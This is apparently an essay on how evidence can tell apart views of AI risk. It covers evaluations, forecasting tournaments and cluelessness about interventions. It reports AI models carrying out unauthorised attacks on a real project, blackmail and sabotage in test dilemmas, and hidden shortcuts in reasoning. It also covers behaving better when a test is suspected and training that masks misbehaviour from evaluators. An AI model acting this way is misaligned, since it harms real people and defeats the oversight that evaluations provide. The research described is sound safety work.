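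If a model is making an honest mistake, giving it the right information should correct both its answers and its actions. Here, the information corrected only the answers. After about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but with all 16 it still attacked in every replay. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

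This experiment separates a lack of information from a failure to act on it, and it is strong evidence against a lack of information. It doesn't show what caused the failure. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they would need details of the training to check. They also found signs of motivated reasoning. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and all of them favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas carelessness alone would probably have produced some errors in the other direction.

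Newer models from Anthropic did better. Opus 5.5 did not attack in any of the replays, but it also wrote more often that it might be under evaluation. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of the improvement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test.

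The overall attack rate can't show whether a new model was trained better or is only more suspicious of tests. Suppose an old model suspects a test in 10% of runs and never attacks in those, but attacks in half of the others, so its overall rate is 45%. A new model suspects a test in 80% of runs, and its overall rate is 10%. If it has only become more suspicious, it still attacks in half of the runs where it suspects nothing. If its training has improved and suspicion makes no difference, it attacks in 10% of those runs. Researchers can compare the two models on the runs where they suspect nothing, but a model may suspect a test without writing that it does, and the scenarios realistic enough to avoid suspicion may differ from the rest in other ways. It would be better to vary the signs of a test at random and keep everything else the same.

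Recognising a test may make a model more careful if it expects someone to judge its behaviour, but less careful if it believes its targets are simulated. Mythos 5 claimed that its targets were simulated when they were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat misconduct in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model has correctly said that nothing there is real.

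The improvement is not general either. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in simulated exercises, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than the company's earlier models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

### When training changes the evidence

A model's written reasoning provides additional evidence, since two models that take the same action may give different reasons for it. But training can make this evidence less reliable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 40 of every 100 tasks, and that its reasoning mentions the shortcut in 30 of those 40. Its developers then train it with a penalty for any mention of a shortcut. Afterwards it still takes a shortcut in 40 of every 100 tasks, but its reasoning mentions the shortcut in only 12 of them.

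Someone who read only the reasoning would see mentions of shortcuts fall from 30 to 12, which could mean either that the model is taking fewer shortcuts or that it is writing about them less. Counting the shortcuts themselves would show that it is writing about them less, because the total is still 40. The count would not show whether the model was concealing anything deliberately, since training might have made certain sentences less likely without giving the model an aim of deceiving its readers.

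### Which training carries over?

A model can also pass a test because it has learned that kind of test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic by giving Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training. They measured how often it misbehaved in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

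| Further training | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two models behave almost identically in these dilemmas, but the model trained to give advice misbehaved less on a separate, broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on dilemmas like those in the test can suppress misbehaviour there without much effect on the underlying problem, and that it makes the problem harder to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. In very different situations, though, it misbehaved far more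 often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

The advice result distinguishes a model that has learned only to handle one type of dilemma from one that has learned something broader. Training on other material had a similar effect. In one experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail.

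The models could not have recognised the test from reading about it, because their initial training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. They might still have noticed that the situation was artificial. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected any kind of test could have shown the same improvement on the broader assessment, which is also a test. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out harmful conduct in situations their evaluations do not cover.

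### Looking inside the model

Two models that behave identically can differ internally. Interpretability researchers measure the activity inside a neural network and try to work out what it represents. If a model behaves well only when it predicts that it will be checked, some of its internal activity should track how likely a check is and influence what the model does. Looking for that activity gives researchers a way to distinguish hypotheses that predict the same visible behaviour.

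Anthropic has begun to report such measurements. The forum writer cheema (2026) describes the company's examination of Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the model internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that treating it as a test was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

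These figures count against the hypothesis that awareness of tests has no bearing on what the models do, but they don't show what the models would have done without that awareness. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether the awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. To find out, researchers would have to intervene on the internal signal of awareness, without changing the situation or disrupting the rest of the model's processing, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

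Internal measurements also need interpretation. Suppose a detector flags 80% of test-dependent models and 10% of others. One flag then multiplies the odds of test-dependence by 8. Further flags on the same model add less evidence, because a detector that wrongly flags a model once will probably do so every time. Researchers can check a detector on models they have trained to have a known aim, but an aim that arises by accident may look different inside the network. If developers train a model until the detector stops flagging it, the training may change the model's internal signals without changing its aim, just as penalising written reasoning may change only what a model writes.

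A map of the system's internal mechanism would only partly solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Their theorem is about behaviour, and the map would exclude many of the planners consistent with the system's behaviour. But someone would still have to decide which parts of the mechanism count as the aim and which count as errors in pursuing it.

### Unfamiliar situations

Tests in unfamiliar situations can reveal differences that don't appear in familiar ones, as the broader assessment did for Kutasov and colleagues. After the July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 varied scenarios and tested eight models in them, so that the result would not depend on one odd feature of the original case. A failure in such a test refutes the claim that a model always behaves well, but a success is weaker evidence, especially if the model can tell that the scenario is artificial. The researchers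 left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the incident because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

Some situations are also too dangerous to stage, such as giving a model real power to take irreversible actions just to see what it does. If the two hypotheses differ only in what they predict there, they are observationally equivalent until someone gives a model that power, and developers have to decide whether to do so before they can see the result.

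## Do rival views of AI's future predict different near-term events?

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It asked them to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their views. The two sides expected quite different things to happen in the next few years, but few of those things had much bearing on their forecasts for 2100. Answering the best question they found would close about 5% of the gap between the forecasts of a typical disagreeing pair.

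An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study with 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records of prediction) and two were experts. The other eleven, all experts, were concerned about AI. Participants argued on an online forum and met in pairs by video every two weeks, when each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

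The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Much of this drop had little to do with the sceptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they still disagreed. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments much as the other side would have. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *#200*) that he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement. But summarising an argument is a fairly low standard of understanding, and some participants complained that the other group had misread them.

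Researchers call this kind of exercise an adversarial collaboration, and it often ends without a clear change of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said that no one's had, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

### How much is a crux worth?

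The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the best into 33 questions. Participants spent up to ten minutes on each of these and about an hour on each of four more detailed ones. For a possible crux C, everybody estimated the chance that C would happen and the chance of catastrophe (U) if it did. The researchers worked out the chance of catastrophe without C from these answers:

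P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

They then scored each question on its value of information, which is how much one person expects the answer to change their forecast, and its value of discrimination, which is how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people.

One question did best for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting a quick and a detailed version together. It asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. In the typical pair for this question, the sceptic, whom the researchers call Blake, gave such a finding a 15% chance, and the concerned participant, whom they call Yael, gave it 31.5%.

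| | Blake: chance of catastrophe | Yael: chance of catastrophe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale. A forecaster's log score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. We can ask how much Blake would expect to gain in log score by adopting Yael's forecast if she were right, and how much she would gain by adopting his if he were. Adding the two gains gives

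D = (p − q) × log { [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)] }

where p and q are the two forecasts. D is 1.13 for Blake and Yael before the answer, 1.60 if evaluators find the abilities and 0.92 if they don't. The researchers weighted the two outcomes by a compromise between the pair's own estimates, which gave the finding a 22% chance. On average D then falls to 1.07, a drop of about 5%. They expressed this as a fall in the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points. Averaging the gaps in the table directly gives 21.7, so the answer is worth about one point on either calculation.

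The gap, measured in points, shrinks on average only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the finding is. Nobody can expect their own probability to move in a particular direction, or they would have moved it already. Yael therefore expects the gap to stay at 22.7 points. Blake thinks the finding is less likely, so he expects the gap to fall to 20.9.

A good crux therefore needs two people who disagree about whether a near-term event will happen but agree about what it would mean. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine that Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and below 1% if it didn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Once they knew whether it had happened, they would agree almost completely. None of the study's questions worked nearly this well for the typical pair, though some pairs did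 better than Blake and Yael. For the participants Flint and Riley, who put the chance of the METR finding at 1% and 55%, learning the answer would remove about 23% of their disagreement. For a few other pairs, it would increase the disagreement.

### Different forecasts that hardly matter

The two groups gave similar chances to some events, such as a milestone in AI coding (a median of 65% among concerned participants and 70% among sceptics), but were far apart on many others. The figures below are each group's medians. The concerned group started from about 25% and the sceptics from about 0.1%.

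| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of the event | Sceptics: chance of the event | Concerned: catastrophe if it happens | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| US requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 21% | 0.1% |
| US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |
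| At least two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |

A large near-term disagreement need not be a crux. The groups differed by 70 percentage points on whether the US would adopt a testing rule, but the median member of each group saw no value in knowing the answer. The same was true of economic growth, which people often bring up in arguments about AI risk.

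The METR question has a different weakness, which is that its most probable result would be only weak evidence. If we treat the two median forecasts, 25% and 1%, as rival hypotheses, a finding that AI has these abilities would favour the concerned view by 25 to 1. But if evaluators don't find them, which even the concerned group thought more likely, the evidence would favour the sceptics by only 99 to 75, or about 1.3 to 1. That result would bring the groups closer together by making the concerned group slightly less worried.

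A forecast near zero also limits how likely a large later increase can be. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because that possibility alone would make the present forecast higher than 0.1%.

For some events, participants disagreed even about whether the event would raise or lower their estimate of the risk. One such event was a year of world economic growth above 15% by 2070. Ten of the 22 participants said this would raise their estimate, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people can control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was on its way.

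The groups also distrusted each other's authorities. If well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. On average, learning the answer to this question would widen the disagreement between the typical pair by about 10%. The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants treated such a change as a sign of new evidence and weren't simply planning to follow their peers. The question is therefore useful for forecasting but a poor guide to the dispute, because it doesn't identify the evidence.

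### Closer forecasts over a thousand years

The two sides came much closer to agreeing when the researchers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. These included extinction, AI halving the human population, and AI causing average life satisfaction to fall below 4 out of 10.

| Period in which one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
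| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly. The figures suggest that much of the dispute is about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450, and three of the eleven sceptics answered "never". Sceptics argued that robots would lag behind software, that some important tasks would still need people, and that society might decide not to deploy powerful AI widely.

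Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the two totals may consist of different outcomes. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%. Those forecasts differ by a factor of 600, while their forecasts for all the bad outcomes by 2100 differ by a factor of less than five. A sceptic could reach 30% over a thousand years mostly by expecting misery or population decline that humanity survives.

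If the dispute is partly about timing, a few years without any of the bad outcomes do little to settle it. If each group spread its pre-2100 probability evenly over the years from 2023, the concerned group would put the probability of one of these outcomes by 2030 at 3.2%, and the sceptics would put it at 0.7%. Seven years without one would then favour the sceptics by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 to 1.

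### Does short-run accuracy show whom to believe?

If no single event settles the matter, people might instead trust whichever side has the better record on near-term questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, a larger study that the collaboration grew out of, allows a test of this idea. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part over four months.

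By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and that the superforecasters were further off.

| AI result | Superforecasters' probability for what happened | Experts' probability for what happened |
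|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but faster progress in language models probably contributed to all of them, so the true figure is much lower. They also concern the speed of AI progress, and someone can be right about that but wrong about whether it leads to catastrophe.

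Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Participants' short-run accuracy did not correlate significantly with their beliefs about any long-run risk. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy so far gives limited evidence about whose long-run forecasts to trust.

With 169 people, sampling error on a correlation near zero is about 0.15 in either direction, so given this null result, a strong link between the measured scores and risk beliefs is unlikely. But 38 questions may measure skill poorly. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk beliefs would show up as 0.15, too small for the study to detect reliably.

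The choice of questions is a bigger limitation. Many were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change beat the individual forecasters, as did extending the current trend. Good scores on such questions may be weak evidence of who would foresee a sudden change. Other questions covered the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines remove from the air, and skill at forecasting these need not carry over to AI. The organisers had not chosen the questions to distinguish between views about catastrophe. The null result therefore counts against using this score to choose between the sides, but it doesn't show that near-term evidence is useless.

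Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that human psychology explains the lack of movement. They found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones. This could be because people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when nobody will soon check their forecasts, or because the worried participants believed in a danger that arrives late. The same people also overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be, which fits the psychological explanation better.

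### Looking for better questions

Researchers might find stronger cruxes by searching more systematically. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each person to forecast the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100, then to name events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that forecast. Sometimes they asked the person to assume that an earlier event had happened. The answers form a conditional tree, a diagram whose branches show how the forecast changes if each event does or doesn't occur.

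The interviews led to 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then compared some of these with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. One of the best was whether AI systems would deprive many people in some country of basic freedoms, for example by keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens out of a national election. The superforecasters judged its answer to be 3.55% as informative as knowing whether AI would cause extinction. The figure for the best question from the websites was 0.28%.

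Ordinary public questions could be improved a lot, but even the better ones are weak. The comparison also measures only how much the superforecasters expected to change their forecasts. If a question led the experts to change theirs by the same amount in the same direction, it would inform both groups without reducing their disagreement. An event like this one could either reveal a danger or prompt governments to deal with it. The experts' answers implied that it would raise the risk overall, but one reader of the institute's summary doubted that this was obvious.

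### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two essays from April 2025 present rival views in much more detail than a single probability. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and superintelligence soon follows. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to spread over decades, as electricity's did, because people and organisations adapt slowly.

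Later that year, authors from both sides wrote a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that alignment was unsolved, and that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks but might still fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that strong artificial general intelligence might not arrive in the 2020s, and that if it did arrive and people deployed it soon, it would not be a normal technology. On this last point they resemble Alice and Bob, who disagree about whether an event will happen but largely agree about what it would mean.

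In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they don't assume that such automation would lead to superintelligence, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones.

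These positions leave the following near-term events in dispute or out of it:

| Near-term event | Which view does it favour? |
|---|---|
| AI keeps improving on benchmarks | Neither, since both expect it |
| AI models misbehave in tests | Neither, since both regard alignment as unsolved |
| AI does a large share of AI research | *AI 2027*, but only weakly |
| AI research speeds up sharply, and AI soon matches experts at open-ended work | *AI 2027* |
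| AI automates much of AI research, but open-ended work and slow adoption still hold back its effects for years | *AI as Normal Technology* |

Much of what happened in 2026 belongs in the first two rows. METR's time horizons kept growing, and Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during the UK AISI exercise. METR's and Naam's findings suggest a gap between benchmark results and everyday research work, which is more relevant. But *AI 2027* also expects such a gap before AI takes over research, so a gap in 2026 is weaker evidence against the scenario than one that lasted long after that point would be. If superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2027, that will count against the scenario's dates but much less against its account of how AI could speed up its own development.

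### Three explanations for the lack of movement

One explanation is that rival views of AI agree about the near term. This fits the two essays fairly well, as well as many of the short-run forecasts in the tournament. It doesn't fit the adversarial collaboration, where the groups gave the METR finding chances of 25% and 1%. Unlike Ruth and Karl, whose trial was equally likely to succeed under either hypothesis, these groups disagreed about some near-term events, but those events were either improbable or, in the groups' own view, nearly irrelevant to catastrophe.

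Another possibility is that nobody has asked the right questions. The conditional trees support this to some extent. But the Forecasting Research Institute points out that when people disagree a lot, a single question is unlikely to settle much, because otherwise they would already disagree less. Several questions together might do better. If ten unrelated questions each removed 5% of the remaining disagreement, together they would remove about 40%. Real cruxes overlap, so the total would be smaller. The study also did not ask how participants would respond to combinations of events.

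The wording of a question can also hide a crux, because people who agree on all the facts of an event may still disagree about whether it is the kind they had in mind when they made their forecasts. One question asked whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behaviour. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance and the concerned group 30%. The listed behaviours included hacking and trying to manipulate people, and Mythos 5 arguably did both during the UK AISI exercise. But the answer is "yes" only if developers then try to disable or destroy the system. A sceptic could also say that the testers had invited this behaviour by leaving internet access on.

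Finally, people may not update as they said they would, and the collaboration showed signs of this. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely change their forecasts, but several lowered their forecasts substantially after governments started paying attention to AI, in one case from 60% to 30%. Their answers also changed with the time they spent on a question. After ten minutes, the median concerned participant said that two deadly AI-caused incidents of increasing size by 2030 would raise the risk of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour on a version of the same question, the median was 17%, below where the group had started.

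If stated updates are this unstable, the 5% figure could be far too low or too high. The researchers could check it by asking the same people again once the answers are known. If evaluators have not found the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, that result should lower Yael's forecast from 22.9% to 19.4%, according to her own figures. Other news will also have affected her forecast by then, so a fair test would have to compare many people and questions, and ask participants for their current forecasts shortly before and after each answer becomes known.

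## Which AI interventions might look the same now and differ in the long run?

Two people can agree about how dangerous AI is and still disagree about what to do. Suppose Ruth and Karl both put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20%. Ruth thinks a grant for safety research would slightly lower the risk, while Karl thinks it would slightly raise it because the research would also help companies build more powerful AI. Both expect the same results in the first few years: new papers, better-behaved models and companies that use the new methods.

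### Simple and complex cluelessness

Cluelessness means having no adequate grounds for saying which of two actions has the better overall consequences. In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves argued that some cases, which she called simple cluelessness, are harmless. Helping an old lady across the road could, through a long chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a dictator. But leaving her at the kerb could do the same, and every such story about helping her has an equally plausible counterpart about leaving her. We can therefore treat the two possibilities as equally likely and decide based on the foreseeable effects.

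Complex cluelessness about two actions, A and B, has three conditions:

1. There are reasons to expect A's unforeseeable consequences to be much better than B's.
2. There are also reasons to expect them to be much worse.
3. It is unclear how the two sets of reasons compare in weight.

Greaves's example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Researchers have good data on how many children the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population for generations, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments don't mirror each other as the stories about the old lady do, so we have no justification for giving each side 50%. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves believed.

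### DiGiovanni's unawareness argument

Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about effective altruism, argues in *Cluelessness* (2026) that every choice is a complex case for someone who cares impartially about all the consequences. The argument has three premises. First, to prefer A to B on impartial grounds, a person needs some basis for expecting that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the consequences, would find A better. Second, a person whose picture of the consequences is too coarse has no such basis. Third, everyone's picture is too coarse, whichever two actions they compare. It follows that impartial concern for consequences never justifies preferring one action to another. DiGiovanni adds that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us.

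Most of the dispute is about how coarsely we understand the possible outcomes. Some have not occurred to anyone, and others are known only as broad categories. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, gives the example "misaligned ASI takes over", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. In this category, the AI might turn everything within reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of what it could have taken. If we value the first outcome at 0 and the second at 10, the category has an expected value of 2 for someone who gives the paperclip outcome a probability of 80%, and 8 for someone who gives it 20%. DiGiovanni sees no reason to choose either set of probabilities, so he keeps both. His beliefs are then imprecise credences, a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. He counts one action as better than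 another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set.

Ruth and Karl's far-future intervention is worth anywhere from −4 to +4 to someone whose probabilities for H-plus range from Karl's 30% to Ruth's 70%, so that person can't say whether it is better than doing nothing. A guaranteed extra benefit of 1 would move the range to between −3 and +5, so the value could still be negative or positive. For someone at exactly 50%, any guaranteed benefit, however small, would make the intervention better than doing nothing.

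DiGiovanni argues that we can't keep assuming the considerations nobody has thought of cancel out, because each new one we discover should change what we expect of the rest. People are also biased toward discovering considerations that support their own eagerness to act or their caution, and it's hard to say which bias is stronger.

DiGiovanni illustrates this with research on AI control, meaning methods that stop an AI system from doing harm even if it has bad aims. He divides the future according to who ends up in charge:

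| Who shapes the future | Change in probability due to the research | Value, version 1 | Value, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | −2 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans | +1 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Total effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

DiGiovanni says he made the numbers up, since his point is that nobody can justify narrower ranges. With these probabilities, the research does good if rule by benevolent humans is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as rule by misaligned AI. The threshold is about double because the research lowers the probability of AI rule by 2 points and raises that of rule by benevolent humans by only 1. If rule by misaligned AI is worth nothing, the research does good at every value he considers for rule by benevolent humans (0.2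 to 2). So a reader who finds version 2 implausible has a specific reason to reject it.

A second pair of estimates is harder to dismiss. In both, the AI's future is worth nothing. The research is worth +0.0005 if it lowers the chance of takeover by half a percentage point, but −0.0045 if it raises that chance by half a percentage point at the expense of better futures. DiGiovanni calls the first kind of problem a lack of outcome robustness, meaning the outcome we aim for might not be better. The second is a lack of implementation robustness, meaning the intervention might not bring that outcome closer, or might do harm in some other way.

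In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session that Tremlett and DiGiovanni (2026) held in July, a reader asked which distributions belong in the set. DiGiovanni answered that nobody has a complete standard for setting probabilities, and that he would include all the candidates whenever picking one seemed arbitrary. That judgement matters because a single pessimistic distribution can be enough to make it indeterminate whether an intervention does more good than harm. According to DiGiovanni, Greaves and William MacAskill don't think any reasonable set includes a distribution on which work to reduce AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how badly such work could backfire.

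Other critics ask where the argument stops applying. DiGiovanni accepts that people can judge everyday choices well enough, because they understand the mechanisms and have a long record of success. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear how coarse our understanding must be before we can no longer make a best guess. DiGiovanni draws the line where the comparison starts to depend on arbitrary ways of filling in the details, but people will disagree about when that happens. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* adds that a question can be very difficult without being hopeless.

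Looking at particular interventions may be the best way to find out how coarse our understanding is. DiGiovanni's argument is strongest against people who simply feel that their work must be good overall, and weaker where we can name the steps by which an intervention would help or harm and look for evidence about each.

### Three interventions with rival accounts

| Intervention | What both accounts expect soon | Where they part | Kind of tie |
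|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research that makes models more useful | Companies adopt the methods, and models do better in tests | Whether companies keep the extra safety or use it up by moving faster | Merely untested |
| Pacing AI development | Companies back the idea, outside evaluators arrive and some releases come later | What rivals do meanwhile, and how developers use the time | Partly equivalent up to a date |
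| Building a movement | More members, money and press coverage | What recruits go on to do, and whether the public turns against them | Merely untested, with some evidence already |

None of these pairs is strictly equivalent, because the accounts imply different later events. But each intervention has only one history, so even people who lived through those events would have to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

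### Safety research that makes models more useful

A method that makes an AI model follow instructions more reliably makes it safer and also easier to sell. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives a favourable account of such work in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that a careful company can lower the risk from the whole industry because competitors adopt its published safety methods and copy its practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

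DiGiovanni describes how control research could also do harm. It might speed up AI progress generally, make companies complacent about misalignment, or attract people who would otherwise have reduced the risk more effectively. He claims only that nobody has ruled out that these harms outweigh the benefits. Amodei accepts part of this worry. He writes that his strategy works best for a company in the lead, but that being in the lead also accelerates the field.

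Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe when very powerful AI arrives is 10%, and a new method cuts that risk by a tenth, to 9%. The method also makes very powerful AI arrive sooner, and each year of lost preparation raises the risk by a fifth. The method then does more harm than good if it brings the arrival forward by more than about seven months. Ruth and Karl could agree about how well the method works in tests and disagree only about how many months sooner very powerful AI would arrive.

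Adoption of the method is weak evidence, since a company that cared only about profit would adopt it too. Measures that cost money or delay a product would be more informative. If such measures regularly spread from one company to others, that would support Amodei's account. If companies adopt only profitable measures, or drop an old safeguard whenever they add a new one, that would support the unfavourable account. Researchers could start counting these cases now, well before anyone builds an AI that could cause a catastrophe. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This is some evidence for his account, but it comes from the company's own chief executive and doesn't show that competitors followed.

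Whether safety research helps or harms in the long run probably also depends on the kind of research. Training aimed at a particular test, as in some of Anthropic's experiments with Claude, is more likely than broader training to give companies unwarranted confidence. Grantmakers can already use this evidence, and shouldn't treat safety research as a single intervention that can't be known to help or harm.

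### Slowing or pacing AI development

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that these companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then be too fast for people to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on the early signatories. The number later reached 1,171, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

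The letter asks for the means to slow down, which is less than asking for a slowdown. Having the option could hardly do harm if people used it only when it helped, so the disagreement is largely about who would use it and how well.

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for an actual slowdown. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets that had nothing to do with their task. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. His November essay outlines legislation that includes outside testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He still opposes a complete pause, which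 he considers infeasible and also undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because people would lose AI's benefits.

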